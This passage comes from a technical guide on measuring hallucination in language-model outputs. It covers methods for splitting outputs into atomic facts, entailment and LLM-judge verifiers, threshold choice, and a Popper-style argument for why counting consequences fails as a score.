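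Cattan and colleagues' QASemConsistency divides sentences further. It draws on a linguistic theory that treats an event and each of its participants as separate statements, and writes each statement as a question and answer. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes three pairs: who bought something (Mary), what someone bought (a book) and when someone bought something (yesterday). The method produces an average of 6.3 units per sentence, compared with 4.1 for FActScore's instructions.

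The choice can change a score a great deal. In one of their examples, a news article reports that a 25-year-old man who had measles has died, that an examination could not establish whether measles was the main cause, and that an inquest will open on Tuesday. The summary describes an inquest into the death of a man who died of measles. It adds that the inquest has already opened and adjourned, and that the post-mortem failed to establish how he caught the illness. FActScore's instructions split this into five facts:

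1. An inquest into the death of a man has been opened. (Not supported)
2. The man died of measles. (Not supported)
3. A post-mortem examination was conducted. (Supported)
4. The examination failed to establish how he got measles. (Not supported)
5. The inquest has been adjourned. (Not supported)

The score is 1/5, or 20%, compared with 7/12, or 58%, for question-answer pairs. The second fact shows why the scores differ. The man did die, but the fact fails because of the stated cause. When it is split into pairs, "Who died? A man" passes and only "How someone died? From measles" fails. The fourth fact also splits into pairs, about who was examined, what failed and what it failed to establish.

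A stricter judge would lower the higher score to 6/12, because one of the seven supported pairs describes the person examined as "a man who died of measles", which repeats the unsupported cause of death. Even then, the same summary scores at least two and a half times as high with one unit as with the other, so support rates from different decomposition methods are not comparable.

Small units seem to make judging easier. Cattan and colleagues had three annotators label each of 3,098 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.67 for answers from search engines to 0.78 for biographies. Earlier projects reported 0.58 for whole sentences and 0.35 for individual words. The annotators also found unsupported pairs in 10 of 74 summaries where annotators marking individual words had found nothing wrong, and a review confirmed the problem in seven of the ten. One of these summaries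 stated that the US had suspended talks meant "to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, when the talks were meant to sustain an existing one.

It is less clear that question-answer pairs rank outputs better. Cattan and colleagues asked people which of two outputs was more consistent with the same source, and by how much. On 37 pairs of news summaries, differences in the question-answer score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with these preferences, compared with 0.11 for a score based on marking words. On 16 pairs of biographies, which are too few to separate the methods, the correlation was 0.71 for the question-answer score, 0.67 for FActScore, and 0.81 for an older method that generates its own questions.

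Those correlations used human labels. With GPT-4o as the verifier instead, the correlation on news summaries fell to 0.54. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported pairs, was between 76% and 82% on the three kinds of text. The question format appears to help smaller models, because Gemma 2 9B's balanced accuracy fell by three to six points when the researchers turned the pairs into plain statements.

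Short sentences are the easiest unit for most evaluators, since any reader or model can check them without training. Question-answer pairs are worth the extra work when you need to find exactly which words are wrong. Qualifiers are also worth the extra work when the output contains many dates, amounts and conditions.

### How splitting goes wrong

The most familiar error is lost context. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits a sentence reporting that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. The second fact becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." A check that every name in the sentence appears somewhere in the list of facts would miss this error, because the first fact contains "Albert Einstein". Only a check of each fact by itself finds the pronoun, which CREDENCE then replaces with the name.

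CREDENCE also checks for merged facts, where one item still makes two claims. Searching for words such as "and" or "because" is crude, since "Paris and Berlin" joins two names, not two claims. In a sample of 200 facts, this search raised a false alarm on 19%, compared with 4% for a grammar parser that looks for a second subject and verb. The parser can still miss merged facts that have only one verb, such as "John's blue car was damaged". Cattan and colleagues point out that this claim can be false because the car wasn't damaged or because it wasn't blue.

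Tran and colleagues show that when a language model repairs its own list of facts, it can split one merged fact and create another in the same pass, so repeated attempts do not reliably remove all the merged facts. They apply fixed rules first, then let the model try once.

Links between facts are easier to lose, and their loss is harder to notice because each remaining fact still looks correct. "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" yield the same two facts, even though cause and effect are reversed. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the two sentences as equivalent.

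The bridge summary has the same problem. It says the bridge closed *after* inspectors found cracks, but the five facts leave out the order. If the model had reversed the order, the five facts and their verdicts would have been the same. Adding a sixth fact, "the closure followed the inspection", fixes this. The news item supports that fact, so the score rises from 2/5 (40%) to 3/6 (50%) with no change to the summary.

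The decomposer sometimes adds content that isn't in the output. This is the worst error for a measure of hallucination, because the evaluator then counts the added content against the output. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that VeriScore occasionally adds context with no basis in the source text. Metropolitansky and Larson see a similar danger in *Molecular Facts*, a 2024 method by Gunjal and Durrett that adds just enough detail to identify the person a fact is about. The model draws that detail from its own knowledge, so it may pick the wrong person.

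The opposite mistake is splitting too much. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on the same six test sets with small open models. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 facts per input, and VeriScore's produced 8.3. Blinded annotators found that FActScore's facts were nearly as complete as those from any other method but almost always overlapped. Some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and facts like this can inflate a score. Splitting has no natural stopping point, so the instructions have to set one.

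### Whether finer splitting helps

Splitting takes time and introduces errors, so several researchers have asked whether it improves the verdicts. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang argued that splitting can make verdicts worse when the claim is short and the verifier is strong, because each extraction error leads to a wrong verdict. They sorted the errors into missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning.

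The TriQua experiments agree with them. On a set of short claims supplied with evidence, a large Qwen model that checked each claim whole had an F1 score of 86.2 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect). The same model scored 85.9 when the claims were split with TriQua's method, 83.6 with VeriScore's and 81.1 with RefChecker's. A smaller Qwen model's score fell further with TriQua, from 87.6 to 83.5. Scores fell mainly because a claim failed if any one of its parts did. Part of the gap may not be real, since a review of 50 errors found many in which the original human label was wrong or unclear.

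A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a verifier that checks it whole may find enough support to pass it. DyDecomp, a 2025 method that learns when to split, usually left responses whole and produced fewer than two units per response. Magomere and colleagues report that it detected only 8% of the unsupported responses among long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Their own method split the same answers into about 30 facts each and detected 50%.

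Verifiers also agree with each other more when the units are smaller. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o grade the same material against Wikipedia. Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.63 to 0.70 on sentences and 0.78 to 0.84 on atomic facts.

The best size for an atomic fact may depend on the verifier. Magomere and colleagues trained a small Llama model to split sentences, first on examples from a much larger model, then with rewards for correct formatting, facts that led their verifier to the right verdict, and facts that passed a quality checklist. It averaged an F1 of 71.8, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's instructions and 65.5 for FActScore's, and roughly matched untrained models 9 and 50 times its size. A model rewarded only for formatting and correct verdicts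 learned to split less, which helped on biographies like those in its training data but hurt on other questions. An evaluator who tunes the splitting to one verifier will probably need to tune it again after changing verifiers.

The strongest case for larger units comes from medicine. In *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators grouped 5,755 atomic facts from medical answers into 2,524 "snippets". Each snippet keeps together clauses that depend on one another, such as a laboratory value and its normal range, or a diagnosis and the findings behind it. GPT-5.4 detected false snippets with an F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.32 for false atomic facts. Among the kinds of snippet that merge several facts, those linked by a cause or a condition gained most. That fits the problem of lost links, since "A because B" can be false even when A and B are both true.

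Iqbal and colleagues also rewrote the atomic facts without grouping them, to test how much of the gain came from clearer wording. For the merged snippets, rewriting accounted for about a quarter of the gain and grouping for the rest.

All six verifiers did better with snippets that people had grouped, but when a program did the grouping, only GPT-5.4 improved significantly, and Llama 3.3 70B got significantly worse. On a set of one-sentence health claims, where there was little to group, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from automatic snippets. The verifiers in these tests judged medical truth from their own knowledge, whereas a verifier given the reference text might recover some of the missing links by itself, though it cannot check a link that no fact mentions.

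Grouping also loses detail, because one wrong clause makes the whole snippet fail, as with VeriScore's sentence about France. For a support rate, it seems better to keep the facts small and add the important links between them as separate facts, as with the closure and the inspection. Grouping makes more sense in medicine and law, where a fact without its condition may mean nothing. An output that makes a single short claim can go to the verifier without being split.

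### Checking a decomposition by hand

Whatever the method, someone should read a sample of its facts beside the output they came from. Bouchard and colleagues give a simple model to follow. In February 2026 they reported drawing 15 responses at random, three from each of five subjects, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had split into 410 facts. Two of the researchers asked the same questions of each response:

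- **Is each fact faithful to the response?** 409 of the 410 were.
- **Can a reader understand each fact alone?** 397 could stand alone. The other 13 were correct but needed the surrounding text.
- **Is anything missing?** The two found three missing facts.

The auditors compare the facts with the output, not with the reference text. "Heavy lorries caused the cracks" passes this audit because the bridge summary contains that claim. The verifier checks whether the news item supports it.

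Given the errors described above, it is also worth checking whether any fact makes two claims, whether any two facts repeat each other, and whether the list keeps words such as "after", "because" and "unless" that connect one fact to another. The Bouchard audit might have missed a lost "after", since an auditor looking for missing facts may not think of a link as a fact. An evaluator comparing several methods should also hide which method produced which list, as Magomere and colleagues did. Their three annotators agreed well on some criteria and only moderately on others, with kappas from 0.5 to 0.88, so it helps to have at least two people check the lists and discuss their disagreements.

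Decomposition errors are rare, so a small sample can miss them. Finding no errors in 100 facts is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, or higher if the facts come from only a few outputs, because one awkward paragraph can produce several errors.

The less a model hallucinates, the lower the decomposer's error rate has to be. Suppose the decomposer invents 1% of its facts, and the verifier correctly marks them as unsupported. This would raise a true hallucination rate of 20% to a measured rate of about 21%, which would rarely matter. But it would raise a true rate of 2% to about 3%, so a third of the measured hallucinations would come from the decomposer rather than the model.

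## Deciding whether the reference text supports each fact

A person can compare the five facts from the bridge summary with the news item in about a minute. For thousands of outputs, evaluators use a program as the verifier. Some programs return a score between 0 and 1, which the evaluator converts into a verdict by setting a threshold. Most programs give only two verdicts, supported and not supported.

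### Entailment classifiers and chunking

An entailment classifier, a small model trained for natural language inference, returns a probability for each of the three verdicts. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) dates their use on summaries to 2019, when researchers found that the standard training sets transferred poorly to the task. One mismatch is length, since a training pair is usually a sentence or two and a source document can run for pages.

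SummaC, a method from 2021, avoids the mismatch by splitting both texts into sentences and comparing every pair. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, write its rule as a maximum. If the reference text has sentences D₁ to D_M, then for an output sentence S

support(S) = max over m of P(D_m entails S)

The highest support score counts because one sentence can be enough to support a statement, even if the others are irrelevant. Kang and colleagues also take the highest contradiction score. If both scores are low, no sentence clearly supports or contradicts the statement, so it is classed as not mentioned.

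In a test on English and Chinese biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference, these scores agreed well with human labels for whole sentences but not for atomic facts. This is a problem for methods that split an output into atomic facts before checking it.

HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) describe in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, applies a newer classifier to atomic facts. It divides the reference text into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal groups of sentences, which gives up to 31 chunks of different sizes. The classifier compares the fact with every chunk, and the fact's score is

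score = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

The highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score can come from different chunks. The paper gives an example with illustrative numbers. In the reference text, a council approves a light-rail extension that the mayor has praised, but the summary claims that the mayor opposed it. The highest entailment score is 0.18 and the highest contradiction score is 0.86, so the claim scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. A fact that no chunk mentions should score near zero.

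On a set of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the hallucinated ones, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were really hallucinated. When the same classifier was given the whole article and the whole summary, it caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, and 83% of those it flagged were really hallucinated. Oukelmoun and colleagues changed the splitting and the chunking together, so it is unclear which change raised the catch rate. On summaries of dialogue, nearly four in five of HallDetect's flags were false alarms.

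Some of those false alarms come from how HallDetect combines the scores. It flags an output if any fact scores zero or below, and otherwise takes the geometric mean of the scores and flags the output if the mean is 0.5 or less. This method can also miss unsupported facts. If nine facts score 0.9 and a tenth, which is absent from the text, scores 0.02, the mean is about 0.62 and the output passes. An evaluator who wants a support rate can skip this step and apply a threshold to each fact's score.

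### When chunking separates the evidence

Suppose a longer report on Harlow Bridge has 16 sentences. The eighth states that the bridge rests on eight supports, and the ninth states that inspectors found cracks in two of them. Together, these sentences entail the second fact in the summary, that inspectors found cracks in a quarter of the supports, but neither entails it alone.

HallDetect's halves are sentences 1–8 and 9–16, and each finer division also has a boundary between the eighth and ninth sentences. These two neighbours therefore appear together only in the chunk that contains the whole report. With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

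| Chunk | P(entailment) |
|---|---|
| Sentences 1–8 | 0.05 |
| Sentences 9–16 | 0.15 |
| Sentence 9 alone | 0.20 |
| All 16 sentences | 0.40 |
| Sentences 8 and 9 (not one of HallDetect's chunks) | 0.95 |

The best available score is 0.40, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the verifier marks a supported fact as unsupported. In a much longer report, even the whole-text chunk may be useless, because the program cuts off anything beyond the classifier's input limit.

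Overlapping chunks prevent this error. Four-sentence windows that advance two sentences at a time keep every pair of adjacent sentences together. But overlap doesn't help when the number of supports is on page 1 and the cracks are on page 9. Overlapping chunks can also still separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which Oukelmoun and colleagues say causes false contradictions.

Larger chunks keep more of the evidence together but make it easier to miss one wrong detail. A sensible starting point is to use overlapping chunks of a few sentences each, and to include the whole text as another chunk if it fits. Each fact is compared with every chunk, so ten facts and 31 chunks need 310 comparisons. That is manageable for HallDetect's classifier, which has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory, but it would be wasteful for a large language model that can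 take the whole text at once.

### Small models trained for the task

Tang, Laban and Durrett built MiniCheck in 2024 by training small models on synthetic cases in which the evidence for a claim is spread over several sentences. The bridge report would make a good case of this kind, because removing its eighth sentence leaves the claim "a quarter of its supports" unsupported. A model that looks for one matching sentence cannot distinguish the full report from the shortened copy.

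The usual test for such checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets whose test set contains 29,320 claims, each with a source document and a human label. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, on which guessing gives 50%. According to *ThinknCheck* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scores 77.4%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024. The paper's own model, also called ThinknCheck, has only 1 billion parameters and scores 78.1%. It writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and a version trained to give the verdict alone scored 57.5%. ThinknCheck scored 64.7% on a separate set of scientific claims, so its accuracy may not carry over to every subject.

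These checkers usually return only a label or score, which doesn't help a reviewer find the error. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to also explain its verdicts. They first had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for public training examples. They discarded any example with the wrong verdict, and any whose explanation did not raise the small model's confidence in the correct verdict. A third filter kept the examples varied, and about 28,000 of the original 52,000 remained.

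After training on these, FaithLens went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. FaithLens earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict. The second reward is a clever way to grade free text automatically, but an explanation could earn it while citing the wrong sentence. Human judges compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, although GPT-4o's were slightly easier to read.

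### Question answering and language model judges

Another kind of verifier turns the output into questions. A program might take "Repairs will finish by summer" and generate the question "When will the repairs finish?" A second model then answers from the reference text, and the program compares its answer with "by summer." The news item contains no answer, so the program marks the fact as unsupported.

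The method is weaker when the question contains an error. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which police investigated Philips for a month over its sales on Amazon, but a summary says they investigated Amazon. A program that asks "How long did the police investigate Amazon?" may well get the answer "a month" and pass the claim. Comparing short answers can also miss a lost hedge. The question "How much will the repairs cost?" gets the answer "£4 million" from both the bridge summary and the news item, although the news item gives that figure only as an expected cost.

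Prompting a general language model to act as judge is simpler. The prompt contains the reference text, the fact or the whole output, and a rule for what counts as supported. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical prompt, which tells the model to fail an answer that contradicts the reference text or adds to it, and to pass one that is incomplete but grounded. The judge replies PASS or FAIL. If the evaluator can see the probabilities the model assigns to each reply, the probability of FAIL serves as a score.

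A judge that receives a long sentence can approve its general meaning and overlook a wrong name. In *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 check each sentence as a whole and, if it passed, check its names, dates and similar items one by one. A single failure was enough to fail the sentence. Splitting the output into atomic facts has much the same effect. Lei and colleagues also allow several statements in one prompt, so that the evaluator doesn't have to resend the reference text with every fact, but they switched this off in their own tests to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

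### What judges miss and what they wrongly flag

Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a benchmark called FINAL to test whether language models can list every error in a summary. They started from DeFacto, a set of summaries whose errors people had already explained, and rewrote the explanations so that each described one error. A language model then suggested errors that the original annotators had missed, and the researchers accepted or rejected each suggestion. This raised the total from 1,627 errors to 2,131. The benchmark has 1,405 summaries, 1,121 with at least one error and 284 with none.

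A model passes a test item by describing the same errors as the researchers did. GPT-4o matched the model's errors to the researchers', with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 against human matching. The table gives F1 scores for the four models tested, all from 2024.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
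| Instructions with examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| FActScore-style pipeline | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Yes-or-no check first, then reasoning | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The best result, 0.67, came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real.

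In the FActScore-style pipeline, the model described any errors it found in each atomic fact and merged the duplicates. Peisakhovsky and colleagues conclude that free reasoning works better than fixed steps, because it averaged 0.60 and the pipeline averaged 0.55. Most of that gap comes from Gemini, whose recall with the pipeline was only 0.30. Without Gemini, the averages are about 0.61 and 0.59, and Llama did slightly better with the pipeline. The result supports letting a judge reason, but it is weak evidence against splitting text into atomic facts.

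The yes-or-no check made the results worse because the models were too cautious about flagging errors and passed many summaries that contained them. Asking the models to list errors, and failing any summary with at least one listed, gave better verdicts than asking the yes-or-no question directly. Perhaps a model that has to list every error examines the text more thoroughly.

The researchers then examined 150 missed errors from each model. For all four models, the most common kind was an addition that is true but absent from the source. In one example, the source reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. The judge did not flag the name. When annotators replaced such additions with false ones of the same type, for example swapping London for another British city, the judge caught 88.1% of the false ones. The source supports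 neither version, so a judge relying on the source alone would have rejected both.

They ran this part of the analysis only on GPT-4o. They also chose additions that the model had already missed, and it might have caught a few of those on a second attempt, but that could hardly account for 88%. When asked about the true additions separately, GPT-4o gave most of them a high probability of being correct, which fits the explanation that it was using information from its training.

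This bias makes hallucination harder to measure. A judge model that shares the writer model's knowledge will accept the writer's correct guesses even when the reference text doesn't support them, and the more the two models know, the more of these guesses the judge will accept.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 100 false alarms from each model and found a different pattern, with two kinds most common. In one, the judge failed to make a valid deduction, as a verifier would if it rejected "a quarter of its supports". In the other, the judge reported an omission, although its instructions were to check only what the summary contained. Giving the judge one fact at a time should largely prevent the second kind, since a single fact isn't meant to be complete. It doesn't help with deductions, so the prompt should explicitly allow simple arithmetic and rewording.

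### Setting the threshold

Programs often default to a threshold of 0.5, usually without good reason. Lei and colleagues tested two trained classifiers on six datasets and found that the best threshold varied by dataset.

Chegini and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. They used language models as judges on six sets of questions, where each question came with a supplied text and an answer, and compared verdicts given after written reasoning with verdicts given immediately. Reasoning made the judges more accurate overall. They then raised the threshold for flagging an answer until the judge wrongly flagged at most 1% of the faithful answers, and measured the percentage of hallucinated answers it still caught. Each table cell gives this percentage with reasoning, then without.

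| Judge | Accuracy | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 83.0 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 46.5 | 60.5 / 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.8 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.8 | 69.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 85.0 / 81.4 | 35.0 / 51.3 | 66.0 / 65.9 |
| K2-Think | 85.7 / 83.1 | 53.3 / 54.4 | 68.2 / 69.6 |

At 1%, every judge caught fewer hallucinations with reasoning, though the difference was tiny for K2-Think. At 5%, the difference mostly disappeared. The researchers traced the loss to overconfidence. As a judge writes out its reasoning, its score moves towards 0 or 1 even when its verdict is wrong, so a strict threshold can no longer separate its mistakes from its correct verdicts.

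There were exceptions, such as QwQ-32B on questions about COVID-19 research. It rarely raised a false alarm when it reasoned, and at the 1% limit it caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised this to 79.2%, and across the six datasets the average usually did at least as well as the better of the two. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number was a poor substitute for using its probabilities. In a parallel test on unsafe content, stated confidence caught nothing at the 1% limit on several datasets.

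Like decomposition errors, false alarms matter most when hallucination is rare. Suppose 20 facts in 1,000 are unsupported, a true rate of 2%. At its default threshold, QwQ-32B with reasoning flagged 10.3% of faithful answers and caught 82.2% of hallucinated ones. If those rates held for single facts, it would flag about 101 supported facts and 16 unsupported ones, and the measured rate would be nearly 12%. With the 1% threshold, it would flag about 10 supported facts and 8 unsupported ones. The measured rate would then be 1.8%, but it would be close to the true rate only because the 10 false alarms nearly offset the 12 misses, and more than half of the flagged facts would actually be supported.

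The right threshold depends on how the results will be used. If people will review every flagged fact and a miss is dangerous, as in a medical record, it is better to flag too much than too little. If the program deletes or rewrites whatever it flags, false alarms do more damage. For a published rate, the evaluator should choose the threshold on a sample with human labels and then keep it fixed. The evaluator can estimate the remaining error from another labeled sample and correct the rate for it.

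### The best verifiers of 2026

In November 2026, "decision models" led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. These models return a probability for a closed question and generate no text. The best, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their system averaged 79.51%. It combines three models from different providers and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it. Their margin of error is about one point either way, so the two systems are effectively tied.

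MiniCheck scored 77.4% in 2024, so scores on this test have risen about two points in two years. Some of the test's labels are wrong, which may partly explain the small gain. FaithLens and the models compared with it were scored on a cleaned version with an extra dataset, using macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels). The gains look much larger on that version. GPT-4o scored 76.1, MiniCheck 80.7, GPT-5.2 86.1 and FaithLens 86.4.

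FINAL requires a complete list of errors, but neither of these tests does. The closest 2026 result is in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, where models had to mark the hallucinated words. On English text, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 73 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 had 43. These scores can't be compared directly with FINAL's 0.67, because marking words is a different task from describing errors. But they suggest that finding the exact error is still hard, and that two leading models can differ greatly at it.

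Models with similar averages can also make different mistakes. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson's three-model system averaged 80.0% and a general frontier model used alone averaged 79.6%, a statistical tie. One of the cheap decision models averaged 78.7%. It accepted 89.5% of the supported claims but caught only 67.8% of the unsupported ones, whereas the frontier model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. The cheap model would therefore give any output a higher support rate than the frontier model would, which a reader could not tell from the two averages alone.

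### Choosing a verifier

A support rate needs a verdict on each fact, which is the main reason to judge facts separately rather than whole outputs. Here too, splitting helps more with long outputs than with short ones. On full news articles with summaries of several sentences, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, given each summary whole, caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from checking one sentence at a time. When Si and colleagues split claims that were mostly short already, the scores of ten verifiers changed by less than one point. For only finding and fixing errors in a short summary, a judge given the whole summary and asked to list its errors is cheaper and probably as good.

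The judge should receive each fact with the whole reference text whenever the text fits, because splitting it into chunks adds errors. Long texts are harder to judge either way. The three-model system scored 81.0% on documents under 200 words and 77.4% on those with 800 or more.

Small models are now good enough for most large jobs. Si and colleagues checked about 1,200 claims with FaithLens for $0.10 and with GPT-5.2 for $15.30, at prices from late 2025, and the two models' scores were almost identical. Checking 100,000 facts would cost roughly $8 with FaithLens and $1,275 with GPT-5.2. A large model makes more sense for a few hundred outputs, where the cost hardly matters and nobody wants to install a specialised checker, or for subjects unlike the small model's training data. Small and large models can also be combined. When two cheap models in Hobbs and Hinson's system both found a claim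 supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, and the expensive model could be skipped. But with their strict settings, this happened for only one claim in five.

Getting a judge to ignore what it already knows is harder than choosing a judge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* reports that models which hallucinate less when writing also tend to be better at locating hallucinations, which suggests that they use the same factual knowledge for both. A judge needs to be told to rely only on the text, but the instruction is not enough. The judges in FINAL were told to look for facts that the source could not verify, and they still seem to have used their own knowledge.

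Making the judge copy out the passage that supports a fact before it gives a verdict helps, because a program can then confirm that the passage occurs in the reference text. In the asteroid example, the judge would have to copy a sentence containing the name Ryugu, and the reference text has none. Another option is to replace real names with invented ones in both the reference text and the facts, so that the judge can't rely on prior knowledge of them. This causes a problem under a rule that allows common knowledge, because a judge that sees an invented name in place of Paris can no longer infer that the city is in France.

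Training can also help. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes REAL, a method that trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to base its verdicts on the evidence and tests it by taking evidence away. Evaluators can run a simple version of that test on any judge. They take facts the judge marked as supported, delete the supporting sentences from the reference text, and ask again. Every verdict should change to unsupported, and any that doesn't probably came from the judge's memory. The test has to use real people and events, because an invented example like Harlow Bridge isn't in any model's training data.

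## Checking what the facts imply, singly and together

So far, the verifier has checked only what each fact states. Readers also draw conclusions from the facts, and the reference text may support a fact but not the conclusion drawn from it, or the reverse.

In the simplest case, the reference text entails a fact without stating it. The news item reports cracks in two of eight supports, so the fact that "a quarter" of them have cracks is supported, and the only risk is that the judge misses the deduction. An unsupported fact can also have supported consequences. Nothing in the news item supports "Heavy lorries caused the cracks", but that fact entails that there were cracks, which the item does report.

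The hardest case is a set of supported facts that together suggest something unsupported. Here is another summary of the same news item:

> Harlow Bridge closed on 3 March. Inspectors found cracks in two of its eight supports. Repairs are expected to cost £4 million.

All three sentences in the summary come almost word for word from the news item, so the support rate is 100%. But the summary omits the word "after", which showed that the inspection came before the closure. Many readers will conclude that the bridge closed first, for some other reason, and that inspectors found the cracks later.

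### Why counting every consequence fails

The share of an output's implications that the reference text supports is useless as a score. An evaluator might try to calculate it because giving the claim about lorries no credit seems harsh when part of what the claim implies is right.

Suppose an output makes only two claims, that Harlow Bridge closed in March (supported) and that repairs will finish by summer (unsupported). If logically equivalent statements count as one, and the language can express nothing except these two claims and their combinations, the output has eight consequences:

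| Consequence | Supported |
|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March | Yes |
| The bridge closed in March, or repairs will finish by summer | Yes |
| The bridge closed in March, or repairs will not finish by summer | Yes |
| Repairs either will or will not finish by summer | Yes |
| Repairs will finish by summer | No |
| The bridge closed in March, and repairs will finish by summer | No |
| If the bridge closed in March, repairs will finish by summer | No |
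| Both claims are true, or neither is | No |

Half of them are supported, which matches the support rate of 1/2. The match is a coincidence, as the general case shows.

Suppose a language has n + k atoms, simple statements that can each be true or false independently of the others. The output asserts all of them, while the reference text asserts n and leaves the other k open. Each assignment of true or false to the atoms is a possible situation, so there are 2^(n+k) situations. Up to logical equivalence, a statement is the set of situations in which it is true.

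The output is true in exactly one situation. A statement follows from the output if it is true in that situation, and it may be true or false in each of the others. The output therefore has 2^(2^(n+k) − 1) consequences.

The reference text is true in 2^k situations, because the k open atoms can take any values. A statement follows from the reference text if it is true in all of these, so the reference text has 2^(2^(n+k) − 2^k) consequences. They are all consequences of the output too, since the output asserts everything that the reference text asserts. Dividing the second number by the first gives

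supported share = 2^(1 − 2^k)

The share does not depend on n, the number of supported atoms. It is 1/2 with one unsupported atom, 1/8 with two, and 1/128 with three. An output with 100 supported atoms and one unsupported atom therefore gets the same score as an output with one of each, although their support rates are 99% and 50%.

The value of n makes no difference because adding supported facts doesn't change how many situations the reference text leaves open. There are 2^k of these, and the output is true in only one. A consequence of the output is supported only if it also holds in the other 2^k − 1, and exactly half of the candidate consequences hold in each of those.

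The share also depends on how many atoms the language has that neither text mentions, so an evaluator could lower a bridge summary's score just by adding an atom about the weather. With m such atoms, the share becomes 2^(2^m × (1 − 2^k)). If there is one unsupported fact, the first extra atom lowers the share from 1/2 to 1/4, and a second lowers it to 1/16.

### Popper's version of the problem

Philosophers of science faced a similar difficulty in explaining how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes Karl Popper's 1963 attempt. Popper divided a theory's consequences into the true ones, its truth content, and the false ones, its falsity content. He defined a theory as closer to the truth than a rival if it has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth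 content.

In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another under Popper's definition. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short version of the proof. Let A and B be false theories.

Suppose A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence f. Then "t and f" is a false consequence of A. B does not have this consequence, because it would then also entail t. So A cannot have more truth content than B without also having falsity content that B lacks.

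Now suppose B has a false consequence g that A lacks, and let f again be a false consequence of A. The conditional "if f then g" is true because f is false. B entails this conditional because B entails g. A does not entail it, because A entails f and would then also entail g. So A cannot have less falsity content than B without also lacking some of B's truth content.

Counting only true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, is worse, because any addition to a false theory would then improve it, however absurd. The claim that there are nine planets, all made of green cheese, would count as closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine planets.

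Applying this to model outputs is only an analogy. Popper compared theories with the whole truth, which settles every question, while a reference text leaves most questions open. The argument about "t and f" still works if we replace "true" with "supported" and "false" with "unsupported". The same substitution breaks the argument about "if f then g", because a text that leaves f open need not support the conditional. Counting consequences can therefore still rank an output with one unsupported fact above an output with two, as the scores of 1/2 and 1/8 do. But adding a supported fact to an output that already contains an unsupported one also adds new unsupported consequences, so the score does not improve.

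### Counting only the relevant consequences

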